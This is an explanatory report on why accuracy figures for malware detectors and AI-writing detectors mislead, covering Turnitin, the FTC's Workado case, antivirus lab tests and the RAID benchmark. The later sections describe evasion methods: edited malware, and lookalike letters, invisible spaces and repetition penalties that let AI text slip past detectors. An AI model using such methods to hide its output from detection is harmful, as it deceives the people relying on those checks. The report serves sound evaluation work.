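Detection rates usually rise when the vendor counts larger units. Suppose an intrusion consists of 20 events, and the detector has an independent 15% chance of flagging each one. If one flag counts as detecting the intrusion, the detection rate per intrusion is 1 − 0.85^20, or about 96%. A vendor could advertise either 15% or 96%. False positives also accumulate, so a rate of 0.1% per event becomes about 2% per session of 20 harmless events. A vendor that quoted detection per intrusion and false positives per event would be choosing the more flattering figure in each case.

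Turnitin's false positive rates for documents and sentences measure different things. Chechitelli's *Understanding the false positive rate for sentences of our AI writing detection* puts the rate below 1% for documents and around 4% for sentences. The document figure is the share of human documents that the detector wrongly flags. The sentence figure is the share of flagged sentences that a human wrote, which is one minus precision. If the detector flagged 1,000 sentences in a test containing 10,000 human sentences, about 40 of the flagged sentences would be human, and the false positive rate in the usual sense would be 0.4%.

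### Inputs without a verdict

Some products decline to judge difficult inputs. Leaving these out of the calculation generally raises the accuracy, as in this invented test:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 AI texts | 700 | 20 | 280 |
| 1,000 human texts | 10 | 790 | 200 |

Of the 1,520 texts the product classifies, it gets 1,490 right, so its accuracy on them is 98%. But it flags only 70% of the AI texts. A teacher who acts only on flags treats undecided texts the same as unflagged ones, and if they are counted that way, accuracy is 84.5%.

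Turnitin does not process English documents with fewer than 300 words of ordinary prose, and it shows an asterisk instead of a score when it labels between 1% and 19% of a document as AI-written. Both rules reduce false positives. Turnitin raised the minimum from 150 words in 2023 because customers were concerned about false positives. A tester who excludes short documents and asterisked results will measure a different detection rate from one who counts them as misses, even on the same essays.

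### Versions and attacks

An accuracy figure describes one version of a product, and vendors often replace versions within months. Turnitin's release notes, *AI writing detection model*, list updates in October 2025 and February 2026 that were meant to catch more AI text. In October 2026, the company changed the design of its English model. Turnitin does not rescore old reports, so two teachers could get different scores for the same essay if one submitted it before an update and the other after.

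An old figure may understate how well the current version handles the old test and overstate how well any version handles new inputs, because AI writing changes too. Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, called AI writing "a moving target" in an interview with Wright. Turnitin's list of language models it can detect ends with models from March 2026, although the same page describes the October update. The list doesn't show customers how well the detector handles anything newer.

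Buyers also need to know whether anyone tried to evade the version the vendor tested. If nobody did, the figure puts no lower limit on robustness. In August 2025, Turnitin added detection of "bypassers", tools that reword AI text to get it past detectors. Even for a detector with this feature, a single accuracy figure does not show how many test texts had been through a bypasser, or whether anyone kept rewording them until they passed.

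### Training data that outsiders cannot see

Testers often use public collections of malware, spam or AI-written text, and vendors can train on the same collections. Suppose 60% of the malicious test samples were in the vendor's training set and the product catches all of them. It catches 70% of the rest. The test reports:

0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 70% = 88%

Let v be the share of malicious test samples that the vendor trained on. If the product catches all of these, its detection rate on new samples is:

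D_new = (reported rate − v) / (1 − v)

A reported 88% is therefore compatible with very different products:

| Share of test samples in the training set | Detection rate on new samples |
|---|---|
| 0% | 88% |
| 30% | 83% |
| 60% | 70% |
| 80% | 40% |
| 88% | 0% |

This can reverse a comparison. If a research detector with no overlap catches 80% of all samples, the product scores higher in the test (88% to 80%) but lower on new samples (70% to 80%).

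Overlap between the training set and the benign test files also helps the vendor, because it lowers the measured false positive rate. Suppose 90% of the benign test files were in the training set and the product flags none of them, but it flags 1% of new benign files. The measured false positive rate is then 0.1%, a tenth of the rate on new files.

Recognising known samples still has some value. The 88% would be a fair forecast for a customer who also meets 60% known samples and 40% new ones. But customers cannot check whether their own mix matches the test's without knowing how much of the test was new to the product.

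Outsiders cannot measure the overlap directly without the training data. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem for language models. Developers had reported the overlap for only nine of the 30 models examined. They had released the training data for four of these and published their method and overlap statistics for the other five.

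A tester can avoid most of the problem by using samples that did not exist when the vendor finished training. The tester needs to know when the product was last updated, and the product must not update itself during the test. New samples may still closely resemble old ones, as malware from the same family does. A test set also becomes less useful with each use if the vendor learns from what customers submit. Turnitin, for example, adapts its model using what it learns from submitted documents, so essays submitted this year may not be new to next year's version.

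### Tests that are unfair to the product

The opposite error occurs when the test inputs differ from those the product was built for. Suppose a detector catches 95% of AI-written essays and 50% of AI-written product reviews. If 80% of the AI-written texts in a test are reviews and the rest are essays, the measured detection rate is 59%. That figure would badly mislead a university that checks only essays, since the detector catches 95% of those.

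An outsider can make this mistake without knowing it, because vendors may describe their training data only in general terms. Turnitin describes its data as AI-generated and authentic academic writing from many regions and subjects, including work by second-language learners, and warns that its detector is unreliable on bullet points and code. An outsider can tell from this that a test on film reviews would be unfair, but not whether the training data included a particular set of essays. A test on essays could therefore seem fair and still overlap with the training data.

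Both errors can occur in one test, and they bias the result in opposite directions. A public collection might contain old essays that the vendor trained on and recipes that the detector was never designed to classify. The tester could then get a plausible detection rate that is wrong for both new essays and recipes, and could not correct it without knowing the size of each error.

### When antivirus products supply the labels

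A test also needs correct labels, and in malware research they often come from antivirus products. A researcher submits each file to a service that runs dozens of antivirus engines, then labels the file malicious if enough of them flag it. If the researcher later tests one of those engines, or compares it with a new detector, the engine is scored against labels that its own results helped determine.

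Suppose a set of 1,000 malicious files includes 100 that no existing engine flags. The researcher labels those 100 benign and the other 900 malicious. An engine that catches 810 of the 900 has a true detection rate of 81%, but its measured rate is 90%. A new detector catches 810 of the 900 and also 50 of the 100 that the existing engines miss. Its true detection rate is 86%, but its measured rate is still 90%, and the test counts the extra 50 as false positives.

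Requiring more engines to agree does not solve this. It reduces the number of harmless files that the researcher labels malicious, but it leaves mostly malware that the engines detect easily, as in the first EMBER benchmark.

Mohaisen and Alrawi point out in *AV-Meter* that even some critics of antivirus labels used those labels to validate their own methods. They instead collected more than 12,000 malware samples from 11 families, which analysts had identified by examining the files, running them and considering customer reports. They then looked up how antivirus engines had judged the samples. Several engines had low detection rates, although at least one engine had detected each sample.

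Manual labels still leave some connection to the industry. The samples came from security operations, so they could not include malware that nobody had noticed, and the analysts drew on the consensus of a private security community. Mohaisen and Alrawi add that the samples had accumulated over 18 months, from mid-2011 to 2013, which may have made the engines look better than they would against new threats. They included no benign files, so they could not measure false positives.

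A tester can use dates to reliably label writing as human. Turnitin checks its false positive rate on more than 700,000 academic papers written before ChatGPT's release, so it can safely treat them as human without running a detector. With that many papers, a measured rate of 1% would have a sampling error of only about 0.02 percentage points.

However, Turnitin also adjusts its model in response to these tests, so it is partly tuning the detector on these papers. With so many papers, a few adjustments should do little harm. A bigger question is how closely old academic papers resemble the essays students write now, often with help from grammar checkers, and testing more old papers would not answer it.

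### The Workado case

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against deceptive advertising, has challenged an accuracy claim by Workado, formerly called Content at Scale AI. Workado advertised that its AI Content Detector could tell "with 98.3% accuracy" whether a text was human or AI-generated, including text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard. The advertisements also said the detector was trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays.

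According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado did not build or train the model. It used a detector that anyone could download, the RoBERTa detector for academic text from Sivesind and Winje's thesis project. The students had trained it on equal numbers of research abstracts written by humans and by ChatGPT. The training data included no blog posts, Wikipedia entries or text from the other AI systems that Workado named. The same project included other detectors trained on Wikipedia text.

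The FTC alleges that Workado took its figure from the students' tests on academic text and never tested the detector on marketing copy, which its customers mainly wanted to check. The students had also published results for non-academic text. Their best accuracy was 74.5%, and the model detected only 53.2% of the AI-generated texts.

When the FTC announced the case in April 2025, it confused accuracy with detection rate. It said that independent testing had found an accuracy of just 53% on general content, but the complaint shows that this was the detection rate. The tests were independent of Workado, but the model's own developers had run them. An FTC official said that the product "did no better than a coin toss", which is roughly true of its ability to catch AI text. But a coin toss would also flag half of all human writing. If the 74.5% accuracy and 53.2% detection rate come from one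 test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the detector flagged only about 4% of the human texts.

These are the FTC's allegations, and no court ruled on them. Workado settled without admitting or denying them. The formal findings in the FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued on 21 August 2025, cover only the company's identity and the FTC's authority to act in the public interest. The FTC decided that it had "reason to believe" Workado had broken the law, which is the standard for issuing a complaint, but it did not find that Workado's claim was false.

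Under the order, Workado may make claims about how well its products detect AI content only if the claims are not misleading and the company already has competent and reliable evidence for them. Workado must keep that evidence, email its subscribers about the settlement and report to the FTC on its compliance. The FTC approved the order 3-0, and each violation can bring a civil penalty of up to $53,088.

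Workado does not have to publish the evidence for its accuracy claims. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) described a duty to post a statement of the evidence online, but the final order contains no such provision, although its definitions still mention one. The FTC also declined to require independent testing, which EPIC (2025), a privacy organisation, had requested, arguing that ordinary customers cannot check such claims themselves. The FTC replied that a company's evidence may include independent tests, and that the ban on unsupported claims was enough.

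The order runs for 20 years, but the FTC can withdraw such orders early. In December 2025, it set aside its order against Rytr, a generative AI company, as part of a review of orders that might burden AI innovation. *Emerging Federal AI Strategy* (2026), by the law firm Mintz, describes this as the first result of that review.

### What vendors could disclose

Vendors have good reasons to keep their training data secret. It is expensive to collect and label, and a competitor could copy it. It may contain customers' emails or students' essays, which the vendor has no right to publish. Attackers could also use it to train a substitute detector and plan how to evade the real one. Vendors have a reason to withhold their test data too, because competitors could train on it and then report excellent results.

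None of this prevents a vendor from describing the test. The records that Workado must keep are a useful guide to what such a description could contain. They include the sources of the test data, the number of examples in each class, the steps taken to avoid overlap with the training data, the reasons for thinking that the test data suit the product's use, and the confusion matrix, which is the table of correct and incorrect verdicts. A vendor could publish most of what a buyer needs without revealing a single training example:

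| Missing fact | What the vendor could publish |
|---|---|
| Mix of inputs | The number of malicious and benign inputs in the test |
| Operating point | Detection rate and false positive rate at the default setting |
| Unit | Whether the rates are per file, message, session or incident |
| Undecided inputs | How many there were in each class, and how they were counted |
| Version | The version tested, the test date and the latest date in the training data |
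| Type of data | Broad categories of text or file in training and testing |
| Labels | How the vendor decided which test inputs were malicious |
| Overlap | The share of test inputs that were also in the training data, and how it was measured |
| Attacks | The threat model and the detection rate under attack, or a statement that nobody tested this |

Some of these facts could help an attacker slightly. The latest training date, for instance, suggests which samples the product has not seen, but an attacker with access to the product can test samples on it and has little need for the date. The exact scores and the list of features are more sensitive, and a buyer does not need them to interpret the result.

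Turnitin (2024) has published a white paper on its detector's architecture and testing protocol, so disclosing a test method is commercially possible. Vendors still have an incentive not to publish their error rates. A vendor that reports 80% detection at a false positive rate of 0.1% will look worse than a rival that advertises 98% accuracy, even if the first vendor's product is better. This is an argument for requiring every vendor to publish the same facts, so that none loses sales by being the only one to do so.

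Overlap between the test files and the vendor's training data is the hardest item to report credibly. After the test, the tester could send the vendor a digital fingerprint of each test file, and the vendor could report what share matched its training data. But exact fingerprints would miss slightly altered copies, and the tester would have to trust the vendor's reply. An auditor with confidential access to the training data could check for both exact and near copies. The independent testing that EPIC wanted would not be enough, because a laboratory without that access would be as uncertain about overlap as any other outsider.

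## Comparing learned malware detectors with commercial antivirus products

Buyers of antivirus software can look beyond vendors' own figures, because independent laboratories regularly test the products and publish the results. Those results are not directly comparable with a research classifier's detection rate. A research classifier such as EMBER's is usually a single model that reads a file and returns a score, whereas an antivirus product combines many detection methods and changes from day to day.

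### One model against many layers

When a file arrives on a computer, a commercial antivirus product may compare it with signatures of known malware and an allowlist of trusted programs. It may also check the vendor's servers for how common the file is and whether anyone has reported it, which is called cloud reputation. If the file runs, behaviour monitoring can stop it when it does something typical of malware, such as encrypting many documents in a row.

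Learned classifiers are often one of these layers. The German vendor G DATA has had one since 2018, according to G DATA's *The real reason why malware detection is hard—and underestimated* (2022). Its author, the malware analyst Karsten Hahn, argues that a layer that detects only 20% of malware is worth adding if it catches files that the other layers miss. False positives are less forgiving, because one layer's mistake is usually enough to block a harmless program. Suppose a product has k layers with detection rates D₁ to Dₖ and false positive rates F₁ to Fₖ. If the layers miss malware independently of each other:

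product's detection rate = 1 − (1 − D₁)(1 − D₂)…(1 − Dₖ)

product's false positive rate ≤ F₁ + F₂ + … + Fₖ

Five layers that each catch 40% of malware would together catch 92% if their misses were independent. Real layers tend to miss some of the same files, so the gain is smaller. If each layer has a false positive rate of 0.001%, the product's rate could be as high as 0.005%. A classifier that catches 40% of malware would look poor in a research paper, but it could be a useful layer if it almost never flagged a harmless file.

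Hahn thinks the tolerable false positive rate for a product is below 0.001%. The Windows folder alone contains about 500,000 files, so a classifier with a 1% rate, which is common in research, would flag about 5,000 of them, while one with a 0.001% rate would flag five. By the 3/n rule, a tester needs about 300,000 clean files with no false alarms to support a claim of 0.001%, which is roughly the whole benign half of the EMBER2024 test set.

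A classifier's detection rate can fall sharply when its developer lowers the false positive rate. Hahn's detector, from a 2014 master's thesis, caught 98.5% of malware at a false positive rate of 8.8%, but only 37.8% at 0.17%, the lowest false positive rate it could reach.

AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026) shows how much the layers contribute. In March 2026, the testing laboratory tried 20 consumer products on 10,000 malicious files. Panda's product recognised 56.1% of the files when scanning offline and 88.2% when scanning online. When the laboratory also ran the files that the scans had missed, the product's overall protection rate was 99.17%. For McAfee, the three figures were 86.1%, 99.2% and 99.97%. Comparing a research classifier with McAfee's offline scan would therefore measure it against a component that missed 13.9% of the malware, while the whole product missed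 0.03%.

### Why a VirusTotal scan is not a product test

Researchers who want to include commercial products in an experiment often upload their files to VirusTotal, a website that scans each file with about 70 antivirus engines. An engine is the scanning component of a product, so these scans leave out most of the product's other layers.

VirusTotal objected to such comparisons in 2007, after a news report claimed that only one of 33 products had blocked some malicious code in VirusTotal's tests. In its reply, which it later republished, VirusTotal (2012) wrote that it had run no such test and that its service "was not designed as a tool to perform AV comparative analyses". It explained that its engines are command-line versions, which may lack the behaviour analysis and firewalls of the desktop products. Some are also built for network gateways, where vendors can flag more files because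 false positives are less visible to users.

According to VirusTotal's current documentation, vendors also "very often" configure their engines specially for the site, for instance by adding stronger heuristics (rules that flag suspicious features) or signatures that are still in testing.

These differences can bias a comparison in either direction. The missing layers lower an engine's detection rate, while stronger heuristics raise both its detection and false positive rates. *Beyond the Hype* (Bridges, Oesch and colleagues, 2020) describes a study by Zhu and colleagues that compared 36 desktop products with their VirusTotal versions. On average, the VirusTotal versions caught more malware but raised more false alarms. A researcher who scans only malicious files would see the extra detections but not the extra false alarms.

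The verdicts of 70 engines are not all independent either. Ten of the 20 products in the March 2026 test used one of three engines, from Avast, Avira and Bitdefender. Vendors also copy each other's verdicts. AV-Comparatives' *Details of False Alarms* (2026) reports that some vendors defend a false alarm by pointing out that other vendors flag the same file on a multi-engine service.

Products that share an engine can still behave differently. F-Secure, TotalAV and Fortect all use Avira's engine, and in the March test their scans detected the same share of the malware. But F-Secure and TotalAV each raised 19 false alarms, while Fortect raised 10. AV-Comparatives suggests that such differences come from settings, additional engines, allowlists, cloud services or delays in passing on new signatures.

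### How a laboratory tests the whole product

For the March test, AV-Comparatives chose recent, widespread malware using data from users' computers, and grouped similar variants so that no single program dominated the set. It installed each product with default settings on an up-to-date Windows 11 system. The product scanned every file offline and online, and the laboratory then ran the files that neither scan detected. If the product did not prevent or reverse all of the malware's changes within a set time, AV-Comparatives counted a miss. A product that left the decision to the user would have received half credit.

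The laboratory started with just over 10,000 samples and discarded some that every product had caught, beginning with the oldest. This makes differences between products easier to see and does not change their ranking, but it slightly lowers every score below 100%. For example, if a laboratory discards 1,000 such samples out of 11,000, a product that missed 110 files scores 98.9% instead of 99.0%. A product's score therefore depends partly on which other products took part.

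Updates make it harder to compare these scores with a research model's. AV-Comparatives stopped collecting samples at the beginning of February and tested the products with their latest updates at the beginning of March. Vendors therefore had about four weeks to find the same malware elsewhere and add detection for it. A research classifier usually receives no updates after training, so if it scored lower on the same files, its older training data could be the reason.

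A different kind of test starts from live web addresses, so a product can also block the malicious page or the download. AV-Comparatives' *Real-World Protection Test Feb-Mar 2026* (2026) covers 200 such cases, with updates and cloud connections allowed. By the 3/n rule, a product that stopped all 200 threats could still have a true miss rate of up to about 1.5%. AV-Comparatives' *Consumer Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026* (2026) combines four months of cases for its overall results.

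Vendors can review the samples they missed only after the test. In one earlier round, described in AV-Comparatives' *Sample quality for the Malware Protection Test*, nine of 21 vendors gave feedback on a set of about 38,000 samples. They disputed 38, and the laboratory accepted 25 of those disputes. The disputed files all did something suspicious, so the disagreement was about whether they counted as malware or only as risky software. The disputes did not affect the rankings. A vendor has little reason to challenge a doubtful sample that its product flagged, so these reviews are better at finding unfair misses than undeserved detections.

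### False alarms beside protection scores

A product could score very well on malware by blocking every program it did not recognise, so AV-Comparatives also tests products on clean files. According to its *Spotlight on security*, the laboratory collects clean files from ordinary users' computers, partly through repair shops, and from download sites and magazine discs. Most false alarms involve files with fewer than 100 current users. Some vendors would prefer a set of only popular, digitally signed files that are already on their allowlists.

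AV-Comparatives tolerates up to ten false alarms before it lowers a product's award. The possible awards, from best to worst, are Advanced+, Advanced, Standard and Tested. These are some of the March 2026 results:

| Product | Malware stopped | False alarms | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky | 99.97% | 2 | Advanced+ |
| Microsoft | 99.93% | 3 | Advanced+ |
| Bitdefender | 99.94% | 4 | Advanced+ |
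| Trend Micro | 99.09% | 8 | Tested |
| Avast, AVG and Norton (each) | 99.97% | 9 | Advanced+ |
| McAfee | 99.97% | 14 | Advanced |
| F-Secure and TotalAV (each) | 99.98% | 19 | Advanced |
| K7 | 99.59% | 24 | Tested |
| Panda | 99.17% | 54 | Tested |

Protection rates across the 20 products ranged from 99.09% to 99.98%, and false alarms ranged from 2 to 54, with an average of 14. F-Secure and TotalAV stopped the most malware but lost the top award because of their false alarms. Kaspersky stopped only one file fewer and raised 17 fewer false alarms. Panda raised many false alarms and had the second-lowest protection rate.

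The results do not include the number of clean files, so readers cannot convert the false alarm counts into false positive rates. Panda's 54 false alarms would be 0.54% of 10,000 files but 0.0054% of a million. AV-Comparatives also counts several false alarms from one application as a single case. The counts are useful for comparing products in the same test, but not for setting a research classifier's threshold to match a product's false positive rate.

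The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members include vendors and testing laboratories, also objects that simple counts treat all harmless files as equally important (*Guidelines to False Positive Testing*, 2016). A false alarm on a file that Windows needs to start is much worse than one on a browser's temporary file. In April 2010, for example, an antivirus update misidentified the Windows file svchost.exe as malware, and affected computers restarted repeatedly.

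AMTSO wants testers to consider how critical the file is, how many people have it and how easily they can recover when judging a false alarm. Suppose product A raises two false alarms, each on a program with 100,000 users, and product B raises 20, each on a program with 50 users. A raises fewer false alarms, but they could affect 200,000 users, while B's could affect only 1,000. The number of users can also mislead, because an old driver for a discontinued disk might be on millions of computers without anyone needing it.

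AV-Comparatives publishes estimates of how many people use each wrongly flagged program, but does not base its ratings solely on them. It argues that the rule behind a false alarm on a rare file may later wrongly flag a common one, and that vendors fix mistakes on very popular files so quickly that a test rarely catches them. AMTSO's weighting is better for estimating the harm from the false alarms a test found, while a plain count may be better for predicting future ones. Both measures are imprecise for the best products, which have only two or three false alarms.

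AMTSO's practical advice also applies to researchers who run a product themselves. Some products use a file's name and location, so a folder of clean programs renamed with long strings of digits may cause false alarms that no customer would see. Others may become stricter after they detect malware, so a set that mixes malware with clean files can give a different false positive rate from a clean set on a clean computer. Neither effect would occur with a research classifier that reads only the contents of files.

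### What laboratory tests show about adaptive attackers

In these tests, every product faces the same threats, and nobody revises a file after a product blocks it. Another laboratory, SE Labs, included targeted attacks in its tests for the second quarter of 2026. But according to AMTSO's *SE Labs Q2 2026 Endpoint Protection* (2026), these attacks used well-established techniques, and every product faced the same attacks.

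The results are therefore ordinary detection rates, which put no lower limit on robustness. A product that stopped 99.98% of the March samples might stop very few files from an attacker who buys a copy of the product and keeps editing the malware until it gets through.

The samples probably reflect some adaptation, because criminals can try their malware on popular products before they release it. But the vendors had weeks to respond before the test, so the score is a better measure of protection against malware already in circulation than of protection in the first hours of a new attack.

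AV-Comparatives argues that cloud detection slows attackers down because they cannot study rules that stay on the vendor's servers. This is plausible, and an attacker who tests a file on a connected product also risks revealing it to the vendor. But measuring the benefit would require testing the product against an attacker who adapts, both with and without the cloud connection.

### An early test of commercial learned detectors

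Bridges and colleagues tested four commercial products on 3,536 files (2,554 malicious and 982 benign). Three of the products used machine learning, and the fourth used only signatures and served as a baseline. The signature product and one learned product ran on users' computers (endpoints). The other two extracted files from network traffic, and one examined them without running them (static analysis) while the other ran them in a sandbox (dynamic analysis). The vendors supplied licences on condition of anonymity.

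The test took place on an isolated network with simulated users, websites and mail servers. Most of the malware came from a public collection, but 403 programs were new and had never been on a computer with internet access, so the vendors could not have trained on them. Another 199 files were polyglots, which are valid as two file types at once, such as a ZIP archive and a PDF.

| Malicious files | Signatures, endpoint | Learned, endpoint | Learned, network, static | Learned, network, dynamic |
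|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office documents (400) | 78.2% | 0% | 87.3% | 73.5% |
| PDFs (400) | 51.2% | 0% | 51.0% | 56.5% |
| Java archives (325) | 8.9% | 0% | 24.9% | 20.9% |
| 32-bit Windows programs (400) | 50.5% | 85.5% | 69.0% | 64.2% |
| 64-bit Windows programs (400) | 23.3% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 75.7% |
| New Windows programs (403) | 3.5% | 48.6% | 39.5% | 55.3% |
| Imitations of advanced attackers' tools (27) | 66.7% | 63.0% | 29.6% | 55.6% |
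| Polyglots (199) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **All malicious files (2,554)** | **34.2%** | **33.9%** | **55.2%** | **54.3%** |
| **False positive rate (982 benign files)** | **0%** | **3.0%** | **6.4%** | **0.7%** |

The two endpoint products had almost the same overall detection rate but caught very different files. The learned product detected no documents or Java archives. On the three groups of ordinary and new Windows programs, it caught 71%, while the signature product caught 26%. Including more documents in the test would have favored the signature product, while testing only programs would have strongly favored the learned one.

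The false positive rates also differed. All of the learned endpoint product's false alarms were on 32-bit programs, where it flagged 29 of the 200 benign files, or 14.5%. The benign files included programs chosen because another detector often misclassified them, so the rate on ordinary software was probably lower. Even so, the test does not show how many new programs the learned product would have caught if it had raised as few false alarms as the signature product.

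About 37% of the malware got past all four products. But the products had no connection to outside servers, which would have disabled any cloud layers, so the overall rates are a poor guide to how well the products would have protected a connected customer. The products have also changed since the test. The result on new programs is the most useful evidence about learning. All three learned products caught more than ten times as many of these programs as the signature product did.

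The test also shows that detection can depend heavily on parts of a product outside the classifier. The researchers sent 200 of the malicious files over several network protocols. The dynamic product caught 145 of them when they arrived as web downloads and none when they arrived by FTP, an older file-transfer protocol. The files were the same, so the difference must come from how the product extracted them from the traffic.

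### The dispute over Cylance's samples

In 2017, a dispute over the security company Cylance showed the risk of letting a vendor choose the test files. Cylance, which sold a learned malware detector, gave a prospective customer 48 samples for comparing products. According to SecurityWeek's *Cylance Battles Malware Testing Industry*, Cylance's product flagged all 48, while its competitors flagged fewer. An engineer at the customer became suspicious of nine of the files, and further tests by the customer, the news site Ars Technica and independent researchers found malware in only two of them.

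Cylance replied that it altered known malware with packing tools to make it new to every product, and that packing sometimes broke the malware by accident. It denied supplying harmless files on purpose. Either way, the scoring counted it as a miss when a product correctly left a harmless file unflagged. If seven of the 48 files were harmless, a competitor that judged every file correctly would have flagged 41 and scored 85%, against Cylance's 100%.

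SecurityWeek describes seven wrong detections out of 48 as a false positive rate of just over 14.5%. That figure is the share of Cylance's alarms that were wrong, or one minus precision. Cylance flagged all seven harmless files, so its false positive rate was 100%, but this is almost no evidence of how it treats ordinary software, because the sample was tiny and every file in it was broken malware.

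Cylance had a reasonable argument for using altered samples. It claimed that most independent tests favoured vendors with large signature databases, and pointed to a shared list of threats that many vendors already knew. The researcher David Harley answered that testers used such lists mainly to certify products, since testing with malware that everyone knows would reveal few differences between them. An anonymous tester said that most laboratories find their own samples by monitoring current threats. The tester accepted that samples from other vendors or VirusTotal could put Cylance at a disadvantage, but considered this a real weakness of Cylance's approach rather than a fault of the test.

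Most of the people SecurityWeek interviewed thought Cylance had replaced independent testing with something worse, though several of them worked for competitors. The head of the testing company NSS Labs disagreed, saying the approach was sound but the execution was flawed. Packing known malware is a legitimate way to test whether a detector recognises new variants, but someone other than the vendor should choose the files and check that they still work after packing.

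### Evasion results from 2026

Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, altered malware on a much larger scale. They ran five programs that automatically edit Windows malware, one of them in two configurations, and kept at most one altered version of each original. This produced 44,347 altered files labelled by family and 33,596 labelled by type.

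The main target was a detector trained on the 2018 EMBER data. It caught 18,750 of the 44,607 original files in the family collection (42.1%), but 98.4% of those had an altered version that evaded it. The detector caught every altered version of the other 309, so its robustness on the family collection was about 0.7%. In the type collection, it caught 73.4% of the originals, and 92.2% of those had an altered version that evaded it.

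Košťál and Jureček found this detector much easier to evade than newer classifiers and leading antivirus products. EMBER2024 caught 97.6% of the original files in the family collection, and file-editing programs that targeted it directly succeeded relatively rarely. Most of the ten leading products they selected also resisted the altered files well, but some other engines on VirusTotal were highly vulnerable.

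They did not name the vendors, because comparing products was not their aim and because the engines on VirusTotal may be set up differently from the products customers use, for example without cloud-based dynamic analysis. They also did not check whether the altered files still worked, so some of the apparent evasions may be broken programs, as in the Cylance case.

The attack on EMBER was also stronger than the attack on the commercial engines. Three of the six configurations used EMBER's verdicts or scores to guide their edits, and the researchers chose the final version of each file mainly by its EMBER score. The commercial engines faced only attacks designed for other detectors, and edits that had worked well against EMBER often failed against the engines.

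Learning to evade one detector can make a program worse than random editing at evading others. In earlier results that Košťál and Jureček collect, AMG, which edits malware to avoid detection, learned to evade EMBER and succeeded 53.8% of the time. The same strategy evaded commercial engines on VirusTotal only 2.3% of the time on average, whereas random edits evaded them 11.7% of the time.

The choice of attack matters as well. The developers of MalwareTotal, another of the editing programs, compared it with GAMMA Sections, which inserts blocks of harmless content into a file. MalwareTotal can make many more kinds of edit, including packing. They reported these evasion rates against EMBER and two unnamed commercial products:

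| Attack | EMBER | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAMMA Sections | 74.3% | 17.3% | 14.9% |
| MalwareTotal | 98.7% | 92.6% | 98.5% |

The two products were far more robust than EMBER against GAMMA Sections, but the difference almost disappeared against MalwareTotal. Since robustness depends on the best attack available, the MalwareTotal results are the better guide for these products, provided that the altered files still worked.

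More recently, 14% to 18% of the altered malware in *PhantomCall* (2026) evaded three commercial engines freshly installed in April 2026. That range is similar to the GAMMA Sections row. It does not show what share of attacks get past a modern product, because a different attack could evade the engines much more often and a complete product could stop some of the files when they run.

These results don't show that learned detectors are weaker than other kinds. The 2018 EMBER detector and EMBER2024 are both learned, and they performed very differently on the same malware. Many commercial products also contain learned layers, so machine learning may account for part of their good results. The 2026 dataset does show that an old public model, which attackers can query as often as they like, offers very little protection on its own.

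To measure what the learned layer contributes, a tester would have to compare the product with that layer on and off, using an equally strong attacker against each version. A vendor could do this with its own product, but an outsider usually cannot disable one layer and leave the rest working.

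## Comparing commercial detectors of AI-generated text and prompt injection

Detectors of AI-written text are in one way easier to compare than antivirus products, because most commercial ones return a score for each text. A researcher can therefore send the same texts to closed and open detectors and set every threshold to the same false positive rate. Several groups have done this since 2024. Their results are more useful to a buyer than vendors' own figures, but they depend heavily on the researchers' choice of texts, product versions and false positive rate.

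### The RAID benchmark in 2024

RAID was one of the first large comparisons to fix the false positive rate and publish it. Dugan and colleagues started with 14,971 human-written texts: research abstracts, book summaries, news articles, poems, recipes, Reddit posts, film reviews and Wikipedia introductions. They had 11 language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, write their own versions from the titles, each under up to four settings. They then altered every text in 11 different ways, which brought the total to more than six million texts.

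RAID tested eight open detectors and four closed ones (GPTZero, Originality.ai, Winston and ZeroGPT). It used the products' scores instead of the vendors' verdicts, and searched for the threshold at which each detector flagged 5% of the human texts of each kind. The figure it reports as "accuracy" is the detection rate at a 5% false positive rate.

Setting each detector's threshold to give a 5% false positive rate makes closed and open detectors comparable, but few customers would use those thresholds. GPTZero's thresholds ranged from 0.03 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. Winston's was close to 0 for abstracts and 0.998 for book summaries. A customer could find such thresholds only by collecting human-written texts of each kind. A 5% rate would also be far too high for a university, because it would wrongly flag one honest essay in 20. ZeroGPT could not achieve a rate as low as 5% on several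 kinds of text, so its results are not comparable with the others.

The simulated attacker knows nothing about the detector and gets one attempt, so each alteration follows a fixed recipe. One swaps ordinary letters for lookalikes from other alphabets, and another puts invisible spaces between the letters. The table gives detection rates for three closed and two open detectors. The last column gives each detector's lowest rate under any of the 11 recipes.

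| Detector | No attack | Paraphrase | Synonyms | Lookalike letters | Invisible spaces | Lowest of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality.ai (closed) | 85.0% | 96.7% | 96.5% | 9.3% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Binoculars (open) | 79.6% | 80.3% | 43.5% | 37.7% | 99.1% | 37.7% |
| Winston (closed) | 71.0% | 52.6% | 63.6% | 26.3% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| RADAR (open) | 70.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% | 59.3% | 82.2% | 59.3% |
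| GPTZero (closed) | 66.5% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 66.2% | 66.2% | 56.5% |

Originality.ai comes first on unaltered text and last in the final column. Its 4.9% on texts with invisible spaces is about what a program would achieve by flagging one text in 20 at random. GPTZero comes last on unaltered text, but none of the recipes lowered its detection rate by more than ten points. Its rate was exactly 66.2% under four different formatting changes, probably because the product cleans up the text before scoring it. (The 99.1% for Binoculars is suspect, since the same characters also make it flag human writing.)

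The final column is still an upper limit on robustness, because an attacker could pick a different recipe for each text, combine several, or change how the language model writes. RAID includes one such change, a repetition penalty, but counts it as a setting rather than an attack. The penalty makes a model less likely to reuse words. On texts from open models without chat training, with words drawn at random from the model's probabilities, it cut Binoculars' detection rate from 72.4% to 0.6% and Originality.ai's from 89.0% to 51.2%.

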